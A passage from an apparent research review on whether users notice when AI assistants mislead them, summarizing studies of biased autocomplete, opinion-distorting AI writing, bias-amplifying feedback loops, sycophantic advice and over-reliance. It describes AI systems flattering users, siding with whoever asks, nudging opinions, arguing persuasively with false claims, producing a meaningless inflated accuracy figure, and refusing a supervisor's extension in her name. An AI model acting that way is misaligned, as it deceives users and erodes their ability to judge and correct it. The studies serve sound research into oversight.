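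The second experiment had a more reliable baseline, because the researchers measured the opinions of its 1,097 participants weeks before the writing task. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms, and fracking. The assistant, GPT-4, leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. Participants who used it again moved towards its position, while the opinions of those who wrote without it did not change.

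Few participants seem to have noticed the slant. Roughly three-quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Dolan adds that most denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking.

In the second experiment, the researchers warned some participants before they wrote and debriefed others straight afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. In Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*, Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says they told people the AI was going to be biased, or had been, and "nothing helped". It is less clear how forceful the warning was, since Science News compares it to the standard notice that a chatbot can make mistakes.

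The failure of the debriefing is the more informative result. If a participant's opinion is still closer to the assistant's after she learns that the assistant was biased, failure to notice the bias cannot be the whole explanation. To undo the change, she would also have to know how far it had moved her and which of her current reasons she would not have had without the assistant.

Williams-Ceci gave Dolan three possible explanations for the shift, which the experiments could not distinguish. People may adjust their stated opinion to fit what they have written, they may infer their opinion from it, or the assistant's arguments may come to mind more easily afterwards. In the first two, people are persuaded by their own writing, which a warning about the assistant gives them no reason to distrust. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would work better if it appeared next to the biased suggestion.

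Warnings could still be useful despite these results. The experiment could have missed a small benefit because its 1,097 participants were spread over at least four conditions (unaided, unwarned, warned and debriefed). A general warning also leaves out which way the assistant leans on the issue at hand, which an overview of the AI's values would at least include.

The Transmitter raises the objection that participants may not have understood the technology well enough. Better understanding might help, but knowing how language models work in general does not tell users which way a particular one has been set to lean. He and colleagues also found that frequent users of AI predicted its choices no better than others did.

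### Distortions that nobody planted

In the experiments so far, researchers set the assistant to take a side, but ordinary assistants also change what people write. In *AI suggestions homogenize writing toward western styles and diminish cultural nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) gave 118 people in India and the United States writing tasks rooted in their own culture. The assistant's suggestions moved the Indian participants towards Western writing styles.

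*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of such unplanned effects, with 2,939 writers and 11,091 readers across its writing experiments. In the main experiment, 1,501 adults in the United Kingdom responded to three political proposals each. For each proposal, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph giving their opinion. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a paragraph for them using either their rating, their reasons or their paragraph. The writers had to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, then choose between it and their own.

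Writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, mostly lightly. They preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases, and in just over half of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better. Convenience can't explain the preference, because they had already written their own paragraph.

Readers who did not know which paragraphs involved AI then rated the writers. When AI was involved, they rated the same people as over four points more politically extreme on a 100-point scale and about eight points more confident. The writers also seemed less angry, more optimistic and much better educated. All three models distorted impressions in broadly the same directions. The effect was weaker, but still present, when the model only rewrote or improved the writer's own paragraph.

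This comparison uses a writer's own paragraph as the standard, but a clumsy paragraph might misrepresent its writer. Röttger and colleagues therefore also compared readers' impressions with the writers' descriptions of themselves. AI assistance made the impressions less accurate, so writers who felt that the AI version captured them better were, on average, wrong about how it would come across.

Writers said they did not want many of the distortions. They approved paragraphs that made their politics seem more extreme, even though they rated their acceptance of AI doing this at an average of 35 out of 100, compared with 81 for making their writing clearer.

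The writers may not have noticed the distortions, which are averages over thousands of paragraphs and would be hard to see in any one of them. Even the change in apparent confidence is only about a third of the standard deviation of readers' ratings for unaided paragraphs. Writers also don't see how they come across to strangers. Any feedback they get may even be favourable, since readers in a later experiment who could entrust up to 20 pence to a paragraph's author gave about 1.6 pence more when AI had helped to write it.

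Alternatively, writers may notice the distortion and accept it in exchange for a better paragraph. To separate these explanations, Röttger and colleagues repeated the task with 669 new writers and showed some of them a notice before they edited and again before they chose. One notice warned that AI tends to make people's political opinions seem more extreme and less open to change. The notices did not reliably change how often writers made edits or preferred the AI version (23% and 58%, respectively, without a notice).

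Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance of possible distortions probably does not explain the preference. That is reasonable if they mean ignorance of the general risk, but the notice described what AI tends to do without showing writers what it had done to their own paragraphs. A writer who rereads her paragraph and finds nothing extreme in it may decide that she is an exception. The experiment shows that people who know about a risk still accept the text, but it does not show that they would accept a distortion they had seen for themselves.

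A third experiment, with 769 writers, gives better evidence that people like features of the AI text that accompany the distortion. Asking the model not to make the writer's position more extreme had no reliable effect. The researchers then trained one program to predict how extreme readers would find an AI paragraph, and another to predict how extreme they would find the paragraph the writer would have written unaided. They had the model write several versions and chose the one whose predicted extremity was closest to that of the unaided paragraph. This cut the added extremity by about 55%, from 7.4 points to 3.4, but the share of writers who preferred the AI version fell from 59% to 49%.

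The less extreme paragraphs also added less confidence and clarity, which writers had said they welcomed. Readers tend to see confident writers as more extreme (the two ratings had a correlation of 0.60), so it is difficult to make a writer seem less extreme without also making them seem less confident. A writer who noticed the extremity would have to give up some clarity to remove it, and might decide not to.

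A safeguard therefore requires users both to notice a mismatch and to reject it. If *H* is the share of mismatches that a user notices and *R* is the share of noticed mismatches that the user rejects, the share that gets through is 1 − *HR*. A user who notices 30% and rejects half of those lets 85% through. Doubling the rate of noticing would still let 70% through. If the user likes the text too much to reject any of it, every mismatch gets through, however many the user notices.

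### When the user's own judgement moves

A user's standard can also shift towards the system's. In the writing experiments this happened within minutes, but the researchers measured opinion only once after the task. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) followed people's judgements from one block of trials to the next, using tasks with right answers.

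They first showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were sadder or happier on average. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition program trained on these answers exaggerated the bias, answering "more sad" 65% of the time. The people's answers were inconsistent, and a program that finds little pattern in its training data can improve its score by favouring the more common answer.

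New participants then judged each set themselves, saw the program's answer and could change their own. Before working with the program, they had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. Among their initial answers, that share rose to 50.7% in the first block with the program and 61.4% in the last. They gave these initial answers before seeing the program's answer to the same set, so they were not copying it. No such bias developed when people worked with other people's answers instead.

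The program would therefore have seemed to its users to improve, like the assistant whose user came to care less about the environment. At the start, it gave the sad answer about 15 percentage points more often than its users did. By the end, the gap was only about 4 points because the users' answers had moved toward the program's, which had not changed.

To find out how aware people were of this influence, Glickman and Sharot used a different task, in which 120 participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were moving to the right. Each participant worked in turn with an accurate algorithm, a biased one that overestimated by about 25 percentage points, and one that made random errors. The biased algorithm increased the bias in participants' own estimates about as much as the accurate one increased their accuracy. But participants said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more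 than the biased one, and they rated the biased algorithm's influence no differently from the random one's.

People may be more willing to acknowledge influence they approve of. That would also fit the 2023 writing experiment, where participants who agreed with the assistant were more likely to say it had influenced them. Participants in the dots task did distinguish the accurate algorithm from the biased one, but they underestimated how much the biased one had affected them.

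Judging sad faces and moving dots is very different from holding moral or political commitments. Someone with a settled view on the death penalty has more basis for resisting an AI's influence than someone guessing about dots. An experiment with the image generator Stable Diffusion comes somewhat closer to everyday judgements. The generator produced white men in 85% of its pictures of financial managers, and after seeing such pictures, participants more often picked a white man from six faces as the most likely financial manager.

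### Longer use and agents that act alone

All these experiments lasted minutes, whereas people use assistants for months. Repeated exposure could strengthen the influence, as it did over the blocks of the face task, but it would also give users more chances to notice a pattern. Someone whose assistant argues for fracking in every email about energy may eventually notice, while someone who has read a handful of suggestions on one topic has little evidence of a slant. Jakesch and colleagues point out that their model was strongly opinionated and that most real assistants would lean less. A weaker slant should change opinions less in one sitting, but it is also harder to notice. None of these studies followed people long enough to find out whether repeated use does more to strengthen the influence or to help people detect it, or whether the changed opinions lasted.

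An agent that acts for its user also differs from autocomplete. It may never change her opinion, because she does not write the biased sentences herself, and she may check an action with real consequences more carefully than a paid volunteer checks a practice paragraph. Röttger and colleagues expect that people with more at stake would edit more. But autocomplete shows the user every word before the text is used, while the thesis supervisor whose assistant refuses an extension in her name gets no draft to correct. The writers in Röttger and colleagues' main experiment received a draft and instructions to edit it until it reflected their opinion, but they left 77% of the model's paragraphs unchanged.

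## Experiments with assistants that agree too readily

A sycophantic assistant agrees with whatever view the user holds, so users who check its values by comparing its opinions with their own will find that they match, even if they wanted honest advice. An assistant that argues for only one side will eventually contradict users who hold the other, and they can notice the disagreement.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The poster had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish on a tree branch. A reader replied that the park has no bins because visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o sided with the poster and called the intention to clean up commendable.

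### Why agreement is a misleading cue

"I did nothing wrong" is an opinion about one case. People who ask an assistant whether they were wrong presumably also hold a more general value, such as treating others fairly or at least knowing when they haven't. An assistant can agree with their opinion yet fail to serve that value, which it could have served by disagreeing.

Suppose a user is right in 70% of her disputes. An assistant that always sides with her is correct 70% of the time, but she learns nothing from its verdicts because they would be the same if she were wrong. An honest adviser that judges 90% of disputes correctly, whoever is at fault, agrees with her in only 66% of them (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1). She is right in about 95% of the disputes where this adviser agrees with her and wrong in about 79% of those where it disagrees. If she chooses whichever of the two agrees with her more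 often, she will choose the assistant, even though only the adviser's verdicts are informative.

A sycophantic reply can contradict what the user wrote and still affirm them as a person. Cheng and colleagues call this affirmation social sycophancy. For example, if someone says they think they did something wrong, an assistant can answer that they did what was right for them. A single affirming reply may be deserved, though, since people are often in the right.

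### Advice about a conflict

In the version of their study published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done. The models did so 49% more often than people did. When an online forum had judged a poster to be in the wrong, the models still sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The researchers tested these models in 2025, but *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found no substantial trend towards more flattery or agreement.

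The 2025 preprint described two experiments with 1,604 people in the United States, and the journal version added a third, bringing the total to 2,405 people. In two of the three, participants imagined themselves as the person at fault in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that took either their side or the forum's. One of these experiments also varied whether the reply was warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants believed it came from a person or an AI. In the remaining experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's actions either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified.

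The table gives the estimated effect of affirmation compared with disapproval, in points on scales of about seven points:

| | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
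| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Repairing the conflict meant apologising, doing something to make it better or changing one's own behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation. A warm tone did not affect these judgements. People trusted a reply less if they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. Warnings had similarly failed to protect people who wrote with a biased autocomplete.

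The live experiment is less informative about detection because its "non-sycophantic" model was instructed to disapprove of the user, and nobody had established who was at fault in these conflicts. Some participants had presumably behaved well and were right to give a low rating to a model that condemned them. The imagined conflicts avoid this problem because the forum had judged the person to be in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and say that people often read neutral replies as approval.

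Participants also wrote reflections on the AI, and Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4o to pick out those that described it as objective or unbiased. These made up 7% of the reflections on the sycophantic AI and 8% of those on the non-sycophantic one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One participant praised the sycophantic AI for "helpful guidance free from bias".

These figures are weaker evidence that people failed to notice than they might seem. Nobody asked participants about objectivity, and more than nine in ten in each group did not mention it. Each participant also saw only one kind of AI. In the live chats, the researchers had fixed both models' verdicts before the user typed anything, so the disapproving model was no more objective than the affirming one. Even a very good judge of objectivity would have had no reason to rate them differently. Still, some people mistook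 an assistant instructed to approve of them for a neutral one.

That mistake may be harmful. In the experiment that varied the source, sycophantic replies had more influence on people who considered the adviser objective. But the researchers didn't assign those perceptions at random. Someone who already thought the person in the story was right would probably find an affirming reply both more objective and more convincing.

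### Who notices

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students new to machine learning to repair two faulty programs, and gave each student two chatbots to compare. The sycophantic chatbot confirmed students' misconceptions and the other corrected them, but the researchers designed the two to behave alike otherwise. Students performed worse with the sycophantic chatbot, yet they rated the two as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they had noticed no difference.

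This study is small, but it is the clearest evidence of failed detection, because someone trying to fix a program has no use for a chatbot that agrees with their mistake. The design helps explain the failure, since the chatbots differed only where a student believed something false, and the student would not have known it was false. Bo and colleagues also left out excessive flattery, which is probably the easiest sign to spot.

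People reading someone else's conversation did better than Bo and colleagues' students. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) asked readers whether a chatbot had, for example, flattered the user excessively or questioned the user's assumptions. In samples of 291 and 295 readers, chatbots instructed to agree and flatter scored higher for sycophancy than chatbots instructed to challenge the user. These readers had no stake in the praise, the questions told them what to look for, and the contrast between the chatbots was more obvious. Any of these differences could explain why they did better. Readers also tended to see the more sycophantic chatbots as more empathetic, so users may mistake sycophancy for kindness.

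In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), participants noticed that the gap between their opinion and the chatbot's had narrowed during the conversation, but they greatly underestimated how much. They also rated the chatbot's sycophancy on a nine-point scale on which 5 was neutral. The averages were 4.6 for a standard chatbot and 4.4 for a personalised one, not a significant difference. The paper reports that at least half of each group chose 5 or higher and interprets this as perceived sycophancy, but participants who chose 5 hadn't reported any.

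Users who detect sycophancy often do so by setting up their own comparisons. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who pretended to be someone else, reframed the question or compared different releases.

### A more accurate assistant that people liked less

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They told an "objective" version to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful, a "soft-sycophantic" version to validate users and disagree only gently, and a "hard-sycophantic" version to agree with users even when the facts contradicted them. The baseline version had no such instructions.

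The researchers put factual questions to each version, argued repeatedly for a wrong answer and recorded how often the model was still correct at the end. They also described 1,591 conflicts from both sides and counted how often the model told each side that it was not in the wrong. Separately, 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the versions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, and then rated it. The last two columns of the table show how much higher than the objective version people rated the others, after statistical adjustment, on five-point scales:

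| Version | Correct under pressure | Sided with both parties | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 19.4% | – | – |
| Baseline | 59.6% | 24.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 44.7% | 40.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 8.7% | 62.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People also trusted the objective version less than the baseline (3.73 against 4.26). Without pressure, all four versions scored 53% to 54% on a general knowledge test, so the instructions had changed how readily the model gave in but not its underlying accuracy.

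Naveed and Fain point out that the participants discussed matters of opinion and never saw the factual test, so the results don't show that people prefer inaccurate answers. The researchers also didn't vary tone separately from agreement, so participants may have liked the objective version less because of how it disagreed. Participants lost confidence in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with it, compared with 3.6% for the baseline. Losing confidence is probably unpleasant, but it may be appropriate on a contested question.

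The comparison between the baseline and the hard-sycophantic version is more informative about detection. People's ratings of the two for respect, satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly, even though their accuracy under pressure differed by 51 percentage points and the hard-sycophantic version sided with both parties far more often. Someone choosing an assistant by how these conversations felt would have had almost no warning of the difference.

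### Three weeks with the same assistant

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants in total. In one, which lasted three weeks, 1,364 people either used no AI or had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o. The conversations were about questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where approval could do harm. The assistant's instructions did not change, so the study tested a fixed mismatch rather than drift, but it shows how people's perceptions developed over time.

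Users of the sycophantic AI felt more understood from the start than users of the other versions, and that feeling grew over the three weeks. They also found the conversations more helpful and were more inclined to act on the advice. Compared with users of the neutral AI, they came 0.37 points closer, on a seven-point scale, to preferring the AI over friends and family for advice, and they were slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70).

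Yet when participants rated at the end how much their AI had validated and challenged them, their ratings matched the assistants' instructions. Users evidently can tell that an assistant agrees with them a great deal. Recognizing that the agreement is undeserved is harder, because it requires some idea of what a fair adviser would have said.

In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that, compared with a neutral AI, one conversation with a sycophantic AI did not make people blame the other party more or consider that party's perspective less. Part of the effect in Cheng and colleagues' earlier experiments may therefore have come from disapproval making people more contrite. But the experiments measured different outcomes, and people could become less willing to apologise without blaming the other party more.

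### When approval is a considered preference

People who like a sycophantic assistant may know that it is sycophantic. Someone who has already made a hard decision may want encouragement, and an assistant that provides it serves one of their values. On this view, high ratings reflect what users want and don't show that they failed to notice the sycophancy.

Ibrahim and colleagues' last study supports this to some extent. They had 500 people talk briefly to all three versions of the AI, without being told which was which, and choose one to continue with. A majority (54.6%) chose the sycophantic version, mostly because they felt it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging version were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. This suggests that some people did perceive a difference in objectivity when they could compare the versions, and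 that many may have cared more about other qualities.

Shaoshuai Meng writes in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, that people flatter each other too and that a less sycophantic AI might seem less empathetic (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). In their reply, Cheng and colleagues accept that the right amount of agreement depends on the assistant's role. An editor and a neutral outside adviser should not agree equally often, and users may expect one system to be both.

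But choosing whom to keep talking to after three exchanges differs from choosing whom to believe about whether to apologise. Ibrahim and colleagues asked another group what they wanted from a conversation about a personal problem. People considered emotional support and validation much less important from an AI than from someone close to them, but valued practical advice and new perspectives equally from both. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which truthfulness was the value people most often said they wanted in AI. Many users probably want both comfort and candour, and may not realise they are getting only comfort.

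Approval ratings can't show whether users notice that an assistant agrees too readily. If 60% of users approve of a sycophantic assistant, the other 40% may be the only ones who noticed the undeserved agreement, or everyone may have noticed and only 40% objected. The difference matters to developers because training on user approval can make a model more sycophantic, as happened with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

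An experiment could separate the two by asking people, before they describe a conflict, whether they want support or an honest verdict. After the conversation, they would predict what the same assistant would have told the other party, and earn money if they were right. Researchers could check the prediction by describing the conflict to the assistant from the other side, even when nobody can say who was at fault. Some participants would use a neutral assistant, to measure how often people wrongly suspect a fair assistant of siding with whoever is talking to it.

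The researchers would then show participants the reply to the other party and let them choose an assistant again. Users who correctly predicted that the assistant would side with both parties, and who still want it, prefer affirmation. Users who expected a fair verdict failed to detect the problem, whether or not they now switch. Those in this second group who keep the assistant may still approve of it after learning what it did, and their answers from before the conversation would help show whether they had wanted affirmation all along.

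Cheng and colleagues nearly ran part of this test. After collecting the ratings in the live experiment, they told every participant whether the model had been set to agree or disagree, but they did not ask for new ratings.

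## Experiments on over-reliance and whether people adjust their trust

People can suspect that an assistant is flattering them and still take its advice, so their ratings of it are limited evidence of how much they rely on it. Researchers measure reliance more directly by recording whether people change an answer after getting the AI's recommendation. Most of this work uses factual questions, because it is hard to tell whether a change is a mistake without a right answer. The AI's accuracy usually stays the same throughout an experiment, but in some experiments an adviser with a perfect record suddenly argues for something false, which is the closest this work comes to studying drift.

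### Counting changed answers

In the usual design, a participant answers a question, receives advice and answers again. As in *Beyond AI advice*, only cases where the first answer differed from the advice count. If there are only two possible answers, either the first answer or the advice must be right, and the participant can err by switching to wrong advice (over-reliance) or by keeping a wrong answer despite right advice (under-reliance).

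Suppose Ana and Ben each disagree with an assistant 100 times, and the assistant is right in 60 of those cases. These numbers are invented:

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected right advice (of 60 cases) | 12 (20%) | 18 (30%) |
| Followed wrong advice (of 40 cases) | 28 (70%) | 10 (25%) |
| Switched to the advice overall | 76% | 52% |
| Right in the end | 60% | 72% |

Ana would also have been right 60 times if she had accepted everything, so her 24 refusals did not improve her score. Ben misses more good advice but does better overall. The switching rate shows only that Ana relies on the assistant more, so researchers need to look at the two error rates separately.

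People can also adjust their trust based on an assistant's record. If the record gets worse, they should follow the assistant less often, even if they cannot tell which answers are wrong.

### Five conversations with an adviser

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested both abilities in four preregistered experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. The questions were tricky, and students got only about half of them right. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

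The adviser was usually OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which is no longer available. The researchers told it to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as it could, using false claims if necessary. In the first four conversations, the assigned answer was right every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others got no feedback.

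The first two experiments tested 123 students with feedback and 128 without, and ended with a question the participant felt unsure about. The third randomly assigned 420 students to feedback or no feedback, and to a conversation or a one-line hint. It ended with a question the participant had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. The fourth retained 386 adults recruited online, of whom 263 discussed the questions with either GPT-5 or another participant and always got feedback.

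The table shows how many people adopted the adviser's answer to the final question after a conversation, according to the adviser's earlier record:

| Participants and adviser | Feedback | Always right before | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure, GPT-4.5 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure, GPT-4.5 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Confident and right, GPT-4.5 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
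| Confident and right, GPT-4.5 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| Confident, GPT-5 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| Confident, human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

People who received feedback relied much less on an adviser that had always been wrong than on one that had always been right, but the adviser's record made no significant difference when people received no feedback. Across all conversations without feedback, the model changed the final answer of 89% of unsure participants and 44% of confident ones.

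The 44% is the more worrying figure because the confident participants all started with the right answer, so every switch they made was a mistake. Jones and colleagues estimate that someone with confidence *c* would switch by chance with probability (1 − *c*)/2, which is only about 3% for the confident participants. The unsure participants without feedback had an average confidence of 23%, so about 39% of them might have switched anyway. The model was also right on about half of their final questions, so many of those who switched ended up with a better answer.

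Even with feedback, 61% of the unsure participants followed an adviser that had just been wrong four times in a row. Given that record, doing the opposite of its advice would have been a very good way to find the right answer.

The one-line hints, which gave an answer without any argument, were less persuasive than conversations, regardless of how accurate the model had been. With feedback, 25% of participants followed a hint after four correct hints and 6% after four wrong ones. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. Since feedback had a similar effect on hints and conversations, participants may have learned only whether the model's answers were a useful clue, without developing personal trust in it.

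### Rejecting an answer without doubting the adviser

In earlier research, people could sometimes judge human advisers without feedback. One way to do this is to notice how often a confident adviser agrees with answers you already know are right. Jones and colleagues deliberately removed this clue. In the first four conversations, every participant had been right twice and wrong twice, and the adviser agreed twice and disagreed twice. An adviser that was always wrong therefore agreed with participants as often as one that was always right, so participants could identify it only by the quality of its arguments.

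The result without feedback therefore partly reflects the study's design. Participants didn't learn how reliable an adviser was from its arguments, but people who usually know the answer might still learn this from how often the adviser agrees with them.

Participants responded to the arguments to some extent. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, participants without feedback accepted 81% of the model's true answers and 48% of its false ones when it disagreed with them. Yet people who had repeatedly resisted false answers were no less likely to give in on the final question. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants may have been sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the model was unreliable.

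On a seven-point scale of how often the adviser said something incorrect, unsure participants who received no feedback rated the always-right adviser 3.0 and the always-wrong adviser 4.0. They noticed some difference but did not act on it. If the same happens with values, a user might overrule an assistant on several individual choices and still let it handle the next one alone.

Feedback made people better at recognising that an adviser was wrong, but not at working out why. Those who had learned that their adviser was always wrong thought it about as likely to have made honest mistakes (5.7 out of 7) as to have been told to mislead them (5.9). The reason matters for misalignment. If the thesis supervisor thinks her assistant misunderstood the emergency, she may give it more background and carry on delegating, which won't help if the assistant ranks rules above compassion.

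### When a good record stops being a guide

When an adviser that had been right four times gave a false fifth answer, it persuaded 96% of the unsure participants who had received feedback. This group had only 24 people, but the experiment with confident participants points to the same danger. In that experiment, the adviser with a perfect record talked 67% of participants with feedback out of a correct answer, compared with 38% of those without feedback. This comparison was not one of the preregistered tests, but the researchers did find that feedback significantly increased the effect of the adviser's record.

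Feedback therefore made people more vulnerable to an adviser that had been good until then, because it taught them a track record that no longer matched the adviser's behavior. Similarly, a user who has checked an assistant's choices for a year and found them sound could be easier to mislead after an update than someone who never checked.

More feedback after the change should eventually correct this. Among unsure participants who were told the right answers, an always-wrong adviser persuaded 56% of those it disagreed with in the first conversation, but only 35% in the fourth. These corrections arrived within minutes, though. If a user learns about one of her assistant's bad decisions every few months, a change could do a lot of damage before she learns about four.

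Reliance also started high. In the first conversation, before it had any record, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people it disagreed with. Trust may therefore depend less on good service than one would expect. Jones and colleagues found only weak evidence that a good record raised trust further. Persuasion rose from 74% to 90% in their fairest comparison, but the difference became marginal in a broader analysis.

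### The comparison with human advisers

The human advisers in the fourth experiment were other participants. The researchers assigned each of them an answer to defend, whether or not they believed it. Across all conversations, GPT-5 got people to agree 83% of the time, compared with 65% for the human advisers. Having a perfect record helped GPT-5 considerably but made almost no difference for the human advisers.

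This is not clear evidence that people prefer advice from a machine. Participants were not told which kind of adviser they had. Nearly all of those who talked to GPT-5 guessed that it was an AI, but those who talked to a person were right only about half the time. GPT-5's messages were also about four times as long and usually better informed. Even when defending a true answer, GPT-5 made false statements in 5% of conversations and the human advisers did so in 35%. The human advisers' false statements included that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. Someone who learns that a human adviser who makes such mistakes was right may reasonably think it was luck. Human experts would have been a fairer comparison.

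The two error rates show what people gained from each kind of adviser on the final question:

| Adviser | Rejected right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 22% | 63% |
| Another participant | 35% | 33% |

Since about half of the final advice was right, these rates imply that roughly 58% of people ended up with the right answer after talking to GPT-5, compared with 66% after talking to the less persuasive human advisers.

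Human advisers were also poor at defending false answers they did not believe, persuading only 26% of people when the false answer they were assigned contradicted their own first answer. Listeners may notice the insincerity or lack of conviction. For GPT-5, the difference in persuasion between true and false answers was only marginally significant, but it did not differ significantly from the difference for human advisers, so it is unclear from this experiment whether LLMs lack this weakness.

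### Explanations, experience and expertise

Explanations are often proposed as a way to help people judge an AI's advice. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the United Kingdom an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. For each lesion, participants saw a melanoma score, a score for how reliable the assessment was, and a map of the image areas that influenced it. They rated their trust in the assessment and estimated its accuracy, and those who estimated best earned a bonus.

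Each of five groups received a different introduction to the system: no examples, confident examples, unconfident examples, both kinds, or both kinds plus a demonstration of the system's limits. The demonstration showed that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the result even though the lesion was the same. Only this demonstration had any reliable effect, and only on some measures of calibration. Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases.

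All participants saw the same explanation panel, so the study can't show whether explanations are better than no explanation. Over 15 cases with explanations, participants' trust did not move closer to the system's actual performance. Only the researchers knew which lesions were cancerous, so this finding is consistent with the no-feedback results in Jones and colleagues' experiments.

Ventura and colleagues also report that the set of cases people saw explained much more of the variation in their calibration than the introduction did, and take this as a sign that participants noticed the quality of the assessments. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because even if everyone had given a rating of 70 out of 100 regardless of what they saw, the ratings would have been close to the truth for some sets and far from it for others. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in calibration,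 but only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings.

Expertise helps some people check an AI's work. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals use an AI agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The instructions stated that the data did not record who had left. Without intervention, the agent invented a label from some of the variables and then predicted it from the same variables, which gave a meaningless accuracy of 90% or more. Of the 15 participants who submitted a trained model, 11 had made this error.

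Experts more often broke the task into parts and questioned the agent's assumptions, while novices more often let it make important decisions. People who stayed more involved understood the work better but finished less of it in the 30 minutes available. Those who trusted the agent more felt more confident and satisfied, but their work was no better. People's stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved they stayed. The study had only 20 participants, so these patterns need further testing.

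In Jones and colleagues' experiments, students who rated themselves as more expert in a subject answered more of its questions correctly, but they were no better at resisting the adviser. Students who liked effortful thinking tended to resist more. Few of the students had advanced knowledge, so the result does not rule out a benefit from real expertise, but it suggests that knowing a subject helps little if someone doesn't examine the argument.

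People may not want to check an AI system's work. In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) had 63 people try a tool that drafts scientific literature reviews and makes users approve its work at several points. After about 15 minutes, 22 people rated their trust in its summaries and reports "without additional human checking" at 4 or 5 out of 5, 22 were neutral, and 19 gave a low rating. Islam and colleagues interpret the high ratings as willingness to accept unchecked output. But they did not observe whether anyone skipped a check or measure how accurate the reports were, so the ratings don't show how often people over-relied on the tool.

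### Choosing which system to rely on

Feedback may also fail to help if it is about a system the user will not use again. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, had 330 people make 30 decisions about skin lesions, loan applications and possibly fake hotel reviews. For each decision, they could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right about 90% of the time and bad ones about 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten were bad. Participants learned after every decision whether it was correct, but ten new systems then replaced the old ones.

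Participants could not learn which system to trust, but they could learn how common bad systems were, since the researchers had told them that the share stayed the same. Yet their estimates of the share did not improve significantly, and they delegated too rarely when bad systems were scarce and too often when bad systems were common. When nine out of ten systems were bad, a randomly chosen system would be right only about 23% of the time, far less than the 55% the researchers expected from people working alone. Participants in that condition who saw no information about the systems, or only an accuracy label, still delegated about a third of their decisions.

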